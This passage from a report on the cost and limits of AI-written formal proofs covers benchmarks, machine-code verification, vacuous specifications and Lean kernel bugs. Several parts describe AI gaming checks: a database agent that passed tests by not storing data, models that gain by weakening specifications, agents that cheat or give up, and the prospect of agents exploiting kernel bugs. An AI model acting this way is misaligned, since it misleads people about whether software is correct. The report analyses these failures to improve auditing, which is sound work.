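The trained model's advantage is probably smaller today. The comparison excludes the cost of generating the data and training the model, and tested Claude without the coding-agent tools that help it write proofs. Newer models also need fewer attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's median cost on VeriContest was $1.20 per theorem, although those theorems came from competition problems, not large systems.

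Spending less on the easy parts of a proof also reduces the cost. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, observe that most goals in a program proof are routine, while a few hard ones often determine whether it succeeds. Their system, CoCo-Prover, keeps a graph of the unproved goals and the lemmas they depend on. A language model decides which goals to work on and how much reasoning to spend on them. It can assign each goal to:

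- an automatic proof search that uses no language model;
- an agent that writes the proof;
- an agent that proposes helper lemmas, which several goals may share; or
- an agent that investigates failures and discards only the work that depended on the mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover on 427 Lean tasks from CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri, with a limit of $30 per task. Each task came with the code and specification, so the results cover only the cost of proving. With GPT-5.6 Terra, CoCo-Prover solved 419 tasks and Humanize, the strongest competing system, solved 410. On those 410, CoCo-Prover cost an average of $0.99 per task and Humanize $1.23, a saving of 19 percent. The saving was 31 percent on CLEVER but only 1 percent on AlgoVeri.

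Yao and colleagues excluded unsolved tasks from these averages because an agent that gives up early or cheats spends little on a hard task and would look efficient. But users also pay for failed attempts, so the full cost per solved task is higher.

CoCo-Prover also benefited more from larger budgets. Raising the limit above about $5 per task produced few extra solutions for OpenAI's Codex agent, which solved 365 tasks in total. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, CoCo-Prover completed 26 of Vero's 43 multi-file projects, while an ordinary coding agent using the same model completed three.

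Switching to a cheaper model saved more than switching from Humanize to CoCo-Prover. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved 417 tasks at an average of $0.40 each, compared with $1.00 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Humanize solved 338 with the DeepSeek model, so the higher total depended on CoCo-Prover's organisation as well as the model.

Better models may make such organisation less important. On AlgoVeri, CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 72 of 77 tasks at about $0.67 each. Ganguly and colleagues' agent, using the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed all 77 at about $0.09 each, even though it also had to write the programs. Being able to choose how to write them may have helped, however, since CoCo-Prover had to work with fixed programs.

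### Whether proofs can save work

Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues that proofs can also speed up development. If an agent has to prove a program again after every change, it can safely try optimisations that engineers might avoid as too risky. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a data-compression program written in Lean. Its proof guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file restores the original. Agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds.

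Tests are a weaker safeguard than proofs for this kind of work. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. A proof that the database returns what users have stored would have ruled that out.

The lean-zip benchmark shows that a program with a proof can be fast, but not that the proof saved any work. Other compression libraries were faster than lean-zip, and lean-zip used more memory. The Rust program was different software, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the proof from the effort the agents put into optimisation. A proper test would have the same agents optimise the same program twice, once with proofs and once with only tests, and compare the work required and the results.

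The proof also does not ensure that a change improves the program. A program that copies its input would satisfy the same guarantee, so benchmarks have to measure speed and compression. Without such benchmarks, verified programs are often slow, as most of AxDafny's were.

Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, tried the method on FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program counts upwards, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". Agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code and proved in Lean that the program prints exactly the right output. In its slowest run, the program produced 334 GB per second, compared with a human record of 224. The two speeds were measured on different processors, but Gopinathan reports that the agents' program also beat the human one on the same machine. FizzBuzz is an unusually favourable case because its complete specification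 fits in a few lines.

In Djinnlang's optimisation rounds, the researchers accepted a new version only if it was faster and Dafny could still verify it. Claude made the interpreter about four times as fast on a billion-step workload, but this cost $546, compared with $73 for the first version. The proof grew from 655 lines to 2,564. It is unclear how much of the $546 went on proofs and how much on finding faster code. GPT-6 Astra's optimisation cost $7.37 and reduced the running time by 11 percent.

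The effort needed to re-verify a program depends on what changed. The seL4 team found that local optimisations always took little effort to verify. However, one new feature that affected less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on.

De Moura's argument is therefore most convincing for programs like compressors, whose required behaviour stays the same while people keep trying to make them faster. Any saving comes after the first proof, so there is none for a program that nobody plans to optimise.

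### Lines, tokens, dollars and hours

A project's measured overhead depends on the unit. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for every line of C, but it took only about nine times as long as the kernel because the team wrote lines of proof about 2.5 times as fast. The ratio is smaller still in dollars. A presentation, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), puts the cost of seL4 at $400 per line, compared with $100 for L4 Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof. This ratio is smaller partly because another team spent about six person-years on Pistachio, nearly three times the effort of writing the seL4 kernel. The presentation also lists a commercial kernel, Green Hills Integrity, at $1,000 per line.

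The choice of unit matters just as much for language models. The table compares the two models' work on the three Djinnlang programs, including optimisation.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof in the final versions | 6,423 | 1,338 | 5 |
| Output tokens | 2.2 million | 127,000 | 17 |
| Cost | $1,026 | $47 | 22 |
| Elapsed time | 21 hours | 33 minutes | 38 |

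Line count is a poor measure of the work a proof takes, because the same theorem can have proofs of very different lengths. In *UnderPar*, Chen (2026) used agents to shorten a set of 60 Lean proofs by 74 percent without changing what they proved, on a budget of $3 per proof. A similar reduction would shorten the proof of Djinnlang's translator from 6.7 lines per line of code to fewer than two.

Langley notes that once a theorem's statement is correct, it hardly matters what the proof contains, except that someone may have to adapt the proof when the code changes, and a complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Langley expects language models to make adapting proofs less of a problem. Line counts are therefore most useful for estimating how much proof text people or models will have to maintain, and they are comparable only within one language.

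Tokens are the best unit for comparing the same model with and without proofs, as Ma and colleagues did in SWE-Proof. Token counts do not translate directly into money, because cached input tokens are cheaper. When Chen changed how the agents' conversations reused earlier text, each call used 24 percent more input tokens, but its input cost fell by about 10 percent.

Dollars are the right unit for setting a budget or choosing between models. The trained Qwen model, for example, saved a lot of money but apparently no tokens. Dollar figures need a date because prices and models change quickly. On a flat-rate subscription, the usage limit may matter more than the list price.

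*Hours* can mean elapsed time or human labour. Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting for the result, and it may rise less than the number of tokens does, as happened in SWE-Proof. Agents working in parallel, as they did on Djinnlang's translator, also shorten the wait but don't necessarily reduce the cost.

Projects that use language models omit human labour more often than any other figure. Paraskevopoulou supervised Claude between other tasks and kept no detailed record of the time. The $1,950 for Djinnlang's translator also excludes the work of preparing and checking 4,088 lines of specification. The seL4 figures consist entirely of human labour, so comparing them with the cost of using a model would greatly exaggerate how much cheaper proofs have become.

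## The extra work of proving existing software

Most of the software that people depend on was written without proofs, and few of its developers will rewrite it. A model that has to prove this code correct can't replace a difficult algorithm with a simpler one, as agents often do when they write their own programs. The model may also find that the code is wrong.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work Anthropic did with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs are very long. One library has about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4 and 6.7 per line of code for Djinnlang's translator.

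### From fuzz tests to theorems

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test calls a library with a huge number of generated inputs and records any crash. Its entry point is a small function that receives the input and passes it to the part of the library under test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. They have four ingredients:

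1. A compiled program. It contains the fuzz test, the library and everything else it needs to run, as instructions for RISC-V, an open design for processors.
2. A model of the computer, which defines in Rocq what the processor and Linux do. The program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
3. A theorem about the program running on that model. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.
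4. A proof of the theorem, which Claude writes and Rocq's kernel checks.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs of that size, so no fuzz test could try them all. The proof has to reason about loops in general, as the Dafny proof of the list search did. In machine code, looking up a list element becomes an instruction that reads from an address held in a register, and the proof has to show that the program may read that address.

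Using fuzz tests saved most of the work of writing specifications, because the tests already defined a successful outcome and that outcome is much the same for every library. But the theorem doesn't cover whether a library's answers are right, so a parser that rejected every input would satisfy it.

Claude also proved a stronger property in one case. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. Few libraries have such a precise standard. For the others, someone would have to write down the correct behaviour before Claude could prove that the code follows it.

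### When a proof gets stuck on a bug

A stuck proof may need another lemma, or the theorem may be false because the program has a bug. Suppose a parser reads a length from its input and copies that many bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The proof has to show that the length is never more than 16. If the code checks the length earlier, the model needs to find that check and prove that the limit still holds at the copy. If no check exists, no lemma will help, but the model can use the unproved statement to find an input that overflows the buffer, such as one with a length of 17.

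Claude patched the bugs it found. OpenNET reports that there were hundreds, all missed by earlier fuzzing. One of them, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

A patch changes the compiled program, so the proof has to be about the new version and offers no assurance to people who still run the old one. The patch also needs ordinary tests, because it could stop a crash by rejecting valid inputs, and the no-crash theorem would still hold.

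Proofs can uncover bugs, which makes their overhead harder to define. A team that wanted those bugs fixed would otherwise have paid for more fuzzing or an audit, so some of the proof effort replaces other work, as it did for seL4. A fair ratio would compare the effort spent on proofs with the effort needed to find the same bugs another way.

It is also unclear how often Claude succeeded. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so some attempts failed, but neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET reports how many. The 239 proofs would be a success rate of 80 percent if Claude attempted 300 targets, but only 24 percent if it attempted 1,000. Any estimate of the cost per proof also depends on the number of failures.

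### Why the proofs are so long

The final proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The 239 entry points average more than that, at about 750,000 lines each.

Claude wrote a billion lines in total, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), or between five and six for every line kept in the final proofs. Counting only the final proofs would considerably understate the work.

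The best illustration is cJSON, a small library for reading and writing JSON. A press reprint of Anthropic's post lists 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of Rocq for it. That is close to OpenNET's figure for a typical program, so cJSON does not seem to be an outlier. The trend and price figures below come from the same second-hand source as the cJSON figures.

Only about a tenth of the cJSON proof concerns cJSON itself.

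| Part of the proof | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of cJSON's C |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 630,000 | 1,600 |
| The part about cJSON | 63,000 | 160 |

The ratio of 1,600 therefore compares a proof about a whole running program with the source code of one small part of it. The theorem covers the program from start to exit, so the proof must also cover the code that allocates memory, the code that reads the input and the code that runs before the test begins. Much of that code belongs to the C library, the basic routines that nearly every C program uses.

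Even the ratio of 160 is about seven times as high as seL4's, although the seL4 team proved a much stronger property. Several differences probably contribute:

- A line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, and the proof has to account for each of them. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a line of C that compiled to five instructions would need 165 lines of proof.
- The compiled program has lost the structure that makes source code easier to reason about. Dafny guarantees that two separate lists stay separate. A proof about machine code has to establish that writing to one piece of memory leaves the others alone.
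- Claude had to prove the code as it stood, even where a simpler algorithm would have been easier to verify.
- Nobody needed the proofs to be short. A reduction like the one Chen's agents achieved would bring cJSON's own part down to about 42 lines per line of C.

Proving properties of machine code also has advantages. The developers don't have to rewrite anything, and the proof covers errors that the compiler introduced. The same model of the processor can be used for programs written in any language that compiles to that processor's machine code.

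### The programs that people actually run

Few people use these libraries on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most people run them on x86 or ARM processors with the C library glibc. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, which is much simpler.

Leip works for Zellic, a security firm that is building a similar system in Lean for x86 and glibc. Before its main function starts, an ordinary C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. One of the routines it runs in that time compares two strings. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The glibc version that ran on Zellic's machine has 316, with 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return.

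A proof of the same theorem on an ordinary computer would therefore probably be longer than the cJSON proof, at least in the part about start-up and library code. Glibc also chooses between versions of such routines according to the processor, so Zellic's proof assumes one particular processor. Someone with a different x86 machine might need a proof about a different version.

Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published their first proof of a full program run on 30 October. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the main function ends as specified. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, a gap that shows how awkward glibc is, but it restricts what the program may do before such a failure.

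### Other ways to prove existing code

Google DeepMind has also verified machine code, but against a much more demanding specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report proofs about libsignal, which implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The code was unmodified and compiled for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

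The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on specifications and a processor model, about 26,000 lines in total, that people have to trust. The prover agents worked by themselves, but a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Most of the human labour would go into the trusted lines, since nobody has to read the proofs. If a reviewer could check 100 lines an hour, reading all 26,000 once would take 260 hours.

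Another approach is to translate the source code into a proof assistant's language and prove theorems about the translation. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code. An agent rewrites each C function in Lean, line by line, and tests the translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A different agent reviews the work after the proofs are finished.

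By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions, or 16 percent of CPython, had passed review. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean, about 150 per accepted function. At that rate, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines. This estimate could be too low if the remaining parts are harder, or too high because the current total includes some work that has not passed review. The agents also produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

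These proofs are much shorter than the machine-code proofs because each covers one function and leaves out the compiler, the C library and details such as memory bookkeeping. But only tests check that the Lean copy matches the C code, so a proof about the copy may not hold for the C code if the tests miss a difference between them.

Replacing the program is a third option, which Anthropic also tried with Python. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET attributes the differences on the other 850 or so to known edge cases. A replacement can be designed for proof, but its users have to accept such differences and do without the parts of Python it leaves out.

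### Reusing a proof

If nine tenths of the cJSON proof concerns other code, much of that work should be useful for other programs. Leip distinguishes costs that a project pays once, such as the proof checker and the model of the processor, from those that recur with every program. A proof about a memory allocator falls between the two, because it could serve every program that uses the same allocator if someone states it as a separate theorem about the allocator rather than about one complete program.

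Sharing work saved Anthropic and Theorem only 17 percent, according to the reprint. That is surprisingly little when so much of the text concerns common code. One possible reason is that copying a finished proof takes few tokens, even though it adds many lines. Another is that the same routine can sit at a different address or compile to a different form in another program, and its proof then needs adjusting.

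The argument for much larger savings depends on libraries that thousands of other programs use. The reprint gives the example of OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, and prices a proof of it at $220,000. That would be $220 per package if 1,000 packages depend on OpenSSL, and $22 if 10,000 do.

This calculation leaves out the cost of using the proof in each package. A theorem about an OpenSSL function would have preconditions, for example that the caller supplies a buffer of a certain size. Each package would need its own proof that it meets them. If that proof cost an average of *d* dollars, the full cost per package would be $220,000/*n* + *d*. For a library with many users, *d* would be the larger part. With 10,000 packages and a *d* of $500, each package would cost $522, of which only $22 would be for the shared proof.

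The no-crash theorems for fuzz tests would not be enough for this purpose. They cover calls from one test program, and another program may call the same functions in a different order or with different settings.

OpenSSL also changes, so the proofs would need updating. If there were four releases a year and each required a tenth of the original proof work, maintenance would cost $88,000 a year on top of the initial $220,000. The work would probably vary a lot between releases, as it did between changes to seL4.

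The choice of *n* also matters. Dividing by the number of dependent packages gives a low price, but most of those packages' developers would never have paid for a proof. For someone deciding whether to fund one, *n* should count only the users who value it enough to share the cost. The whole $220,000 is due before any of them benefits.

### How fast the cost is falling

Claude Opus 5.5 used about 40 percent fewer tokens for this work than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. If the 17 percent saved by sharing is also measured in tokens, and the two savings don't overlap, together they cut token use by about half.

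Theorem makes a much more ambitious estimate, that the speed of verification will double every two months, which would make it 64 times as fast after a year. The step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is weak support for such a trend, because it is only one comparison between neighbouring models. Reducing token use 64-fold in a year would take more than eight improvements of that size.

Faster proofs are also not necessarily cheaper, because a newer model that uses fewer tokens saves money only if its price per token does not rise by as much. It is also unclear how much human labour the project took. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. If all of them had worked on the project full time for four weeks, they would have spent more than a person-year on it, but their actual hours could be much lower or higher.

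Cost forecasts depend heavily on the assumed trend. If the cost of the OpenSSL proof halved every two months, it would fall from $220,000 to about $3,400 in a year, compared with $55,000 if it halved every six months.

The reprint also includes a forecast of $134 million. At $220,000 each, that would pay for about 610 proofs like OpenSSL's. If the price halved every two months for a year, it would pay for about 39,000. How much verified software the money would buy therefore depends mostly on the price trend, which has the least evidence behind it.

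Theorem sells verification, so it benefits if customers expect prices to collapse, and Anthropic sells the model that writes the proofs. These interests are no reason to doubt the proofs, which Anthropic has invited others to check. The forecasts can't be checked until prices have either fallen or not. The measured 40 percent saving is a safer basis for a budget today than the two-month doubling, but even that saving may not carry over to x86 programs or to theorems about more than the absence of crashes.

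## What a passing proof leaves unchecked

A verifier proves that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the user needs. It also doesn't check whether people run the same program it verified, or whether the machine running it behaves as the proof assumes. Any of these can go wrong while the reported success rate stays at 100 percent, and few published costs include the work of checking them.

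### A sorting contract that forgets the elements

Suppose someone asks for a method that sorts a list, and a model writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the output to be in increasing order. An empty list has no elements out of order, so Dafny accepts a method that throws its input away. This is a *vacuous specification*, one so weak that a useless program satisfies it. A real sorting program would pass too, so Dafny's verdict can't distinguish between them. One more line fixes the problem:

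```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A Dafny specification for sorting can require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each occurring the same number of times, by comparing their multisets. Dafny then rejects a program that always returns the empty list. But a real sorting program also becomes harder to prove, because its invariants have to show that no step loses or duplicates an element. If a system rewards a model only for passing proofs, the model does better by leaving this requirement out.

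*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to introduce a test of whether language models notice such faults. The test includes 182 mismatched pairs of English requirements and Dafny contracts, based on 62 textbook programs, and Dafny verifies the code in all 182. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the contract describes removing the last. Djinnlang's rule that every input must have exactly one acceptable output would expose the sorting contract, which allows many outputs, but it would miss this fault because the contract allows only one output for each input, even though that output is wrong.

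When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given each requirement together with its contract, it wrongly rejected 20 percent of the correct contracts and missed a quarter of the faults in the English requirements. Amster and colleagues got better results by having one model translate the contract into English without access to the requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. This raised the average of the success rates on matching and mismatched pairs from 84.0 to 93.1 percent. About half of that gain came from adding a list of harmless rewrites and common faults to the instructions, since a single call with the list reached 88.9 percent. A single call to a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 95.6 percent with the same list.

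Another way to detect a weak specification is to count how many slightly altered programs the verifier rejects, as SWE-Proof's checks did. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this test to a Java method that switches a letter between upper and lower case. An exact specification scored 0.94. A model's specification scored 0.36, although the verifier had accepted the original program with it. The empty specification `ensures true` scored 0.09, only because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in one altered program.

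A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false statement became provable.

### Three failures behind one success rate

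*Verified but Vacuous*, published in November 2026, measures how much a verifier's acceptance rate can hide. Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **The verifier rejects the program.** Running Dafny reveals this.
- **The proof has no link to the specification.** The systems they tested keep the specification in a separate file. An automatic check, which takes less than 10 milliseconds, looks for at least one postcondition that names a function or predicate from that file.
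- **The specification does not capture the requirement.** Hidden tests of the finished program give indirect evidence of this. A more direct check, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into runnable code and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

The link check can't replace the tests. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification file defines a correct answer as any non-negative number. A method that always returns 0 can refer to that definition and pass, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

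Vempaty and colleagues first applied the link check to the Dafny-to-Python method described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten samples per problem. The last two rows of the table are percentages of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| A postcondition named part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

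The method's prompt probably explains much of the gap. Its example has test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes the test cases hold during verification and checks them when the program runs. The last row also understates what the proofs establish, because the link check rejects postconditions that name nothing from the other file, even `ensures r == 2 * x`, which fully determines the result. The middle row is the fairer measure, but even there about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the HumanEval problems, only 77.4 percent of the samples passed.

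The second experiment used VCG, the researchers' own system, which writes programs in Dafny, translates them to Rust, and enforces the link check. Of its fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5 percent) still failed hidden tests on MBPP-Rust, a set of short problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed on 687 problems from VeriContest. Weak specifications may not have caused all of these failures. Errors in the translation or the test software could explain some of them, or the programs could be too slow, as most of AxDafny's were.

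Post2Exe gives stronger evidence about the specifications. The table follows all 6,870 attempts on the VeriContest problems.

| Requirement | Attempts that met it | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| Specification also passed its checks | 535 | 7.8% |

Of the programs that had a valid proof and passed their tests, 59 percent had a specification that failed the checks. Most of these programs may well be correct, but their proofs do not show that they are.

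On HumanEval, the test pass rate was 14.0 percentage points lower for samples with a postcondition than for samples without one. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often on harder problems, so this gap is not a reliable measure of how much writing one reduces success.

### Scoring what a theorem covers

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* bases its score partly on what the theorems state. An agent receives a Python program and writes a Lean version with tests, specifications and theorems. Each of the 884 tasks has a reference file that a person has reviewed. A high score requires a file that compiles, contains real formal content and has theorems that cover those in the reference. A language model judges the coverage, because two theorems can mean the same thing in different words.

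In one pair of tasks, a function copies bytes into a buffer. The safe version raises an error if the source is longer than the destination, and the unsafe version doesn't check. A theorem that only restates what the function returns could be proved for either version. The reference theorem is that the source fits in the destination whenever the copy succeeds. An implementation that never raises an error would violate this theorem.

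OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced files that always compiled, but their coverage scores were only 0.102 and 0.098 out of 1. Many theorems also had placeholders instead of proofs. These models are from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. The judge is also imperfect. In a separate check, a model's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.61.

Comparing theorems with a reference also assumes that the reference is the only sensible interpretation of the problem description. Besides the 80 problems with faulty references, Sosso and colleagues found 13 in their audit of CLEVER for which a model had interpreted the description reasonably but differently from the reference. Only the person who wanted the program can say which interpretation is right in such cases.

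### Proofs about a copy of the program

Dafny and Verus check the program itself, so a program that passes can differ little from its specification, provided the proof gate bans commands that skip the proof. It can differ more when the proof is about a separate model of the code.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database that uses a published method called Raft to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the real code.

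Developers can test a model of a program against the program itself, as in the CPython project, but Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator, ideally one that has been proved correct. Correcting a mistake in one of the translator's rules fixes every program translated with that rule.

### A verified zlib and its runtime

A proof may also cover only part of a program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes a fuzz test of lean-zip, the compression program discussed earlier. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test would not know the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

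One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested *n* + 24 bytes of memory. Its 64-bit numbers return to zero after 2^64 − 1, so for the largest possible *n* the sum was 23, and the program received a 23-byte buffer for much more data. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then.

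The result is good evidence that proofs work for the code they cover. But anyone who installs lean-zip also runs the archive reader and the runtime, and the theorem about compression covers neither. Anthropic's theorems about RISC-V programs cover all the compiled code, which closes this gap but makes the proofs much longer.

Runtime bugs can also undermine proofs. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which saves time but means the compiler and runtime must also be trusted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a runtime bug in this way to produce a bogus proof of the theorem. Listing the proof's axioms reveals the use of compiled code, which appears as an extra axiom.

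### A false proof that Lean's kernel accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean accepted it although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the error to a missing check in the kernel. When one data type was defined in terms of another, the kernel could drop some of the type's parameters without checking them. A malformed parameter could then make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

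The bug affected every Lean release before 4.32.2, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, and a false proof that used it would list no suspicious axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Ordinary proofs were at little risk because Lean's usual front end catches the malformed parameter, so an attacker had to write code that sends the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

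An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this bug, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the same false proof through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that such checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs show that a second kernel can stop a false proof, but not how often it would do so in normal use, because people found them by looking for them.

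The threat of AI agents exploiting Lean bugs is so far mostly hypothetical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent do this without being asked to. Protection also now takes little effort for most projects. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a Lean command, available since October, that rechecks a project with several kernels. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency and checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. Rechecking with external kernels does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

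### Auditing a proof written by an AI

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's project, sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. They lead to these steps:

1. Read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, and compare them with the informal claim.
2. Compile the project in a sandbox, since unreviewed code could damage the computer.
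3. List the axioms. The Lean Language Reference identifies three as standard. An entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and any other axiom needs a justification.
4. Recheck the proof with a second, up-to-date kernel.

After a proof about a program passes, someone still has to confirm that the code in the theorem is the code that people will run, and identify what the theorem leaves out, such as lean-zip's archive reader and the Lean runtime.

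Computers do most of the work in steps 2 to 4, but they can need a lot of resources to do it. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used up all the memory on the Xena author's machine, so Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Step 1 needs an expert. Some mistakes are easy to spot, such as a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Others are hidden in definitions and harder to find. The AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest part carefully. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed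 that it did.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same audit of the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. No kernel could have found those 13 because the website's text is not part of a kernel's input.

### Whether specifications are easier to review

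Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specifications, models and assumptions. Before a prover can start on a queue shared by several parts of a program, for example, someone has to decide whether the proof should cover memory safety, the order of items or both, and whether to assume that the system can run out of memory. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the failed specifications in SWE-Proof and CLEVER also support it.

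Even a flawed specification may be useful. Tolmach and Klaus also describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software libraries. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The specification did not have to be complete, because a programmer can confirm each bug in the code. A proof gate lacks this safeguard because it relies on the specification when the proof passes.

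People also tend to notice when a specification demands too much. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so every attempt to prove it will fail and someone may investigate. The Xena author considers Axiom's successful proof the best evidence that its statement of the classification is right. When a specification demands too little, there is no failed proof to prompt an investigation, because weakening a specification makes the proof easier.

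Reviewing a specification may be faster than reviewing code, but the number of lines saved varies widely. The specifications for Djinnlang's three test programs total 317 lines. Claude's first versions of the programs have 1,008 lines, so a reviewer would read 69 percent fewer lines by reading the specifications instead. GPT-6 Astra's have 335, a saving of only 5 percent. A line of logic may also take longer to understand than a line of code. The advantage grows when the code changes often, as lean-zip's did, because reviewers don't have to reread the theorem for each version.

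### How audits add to proof overhead

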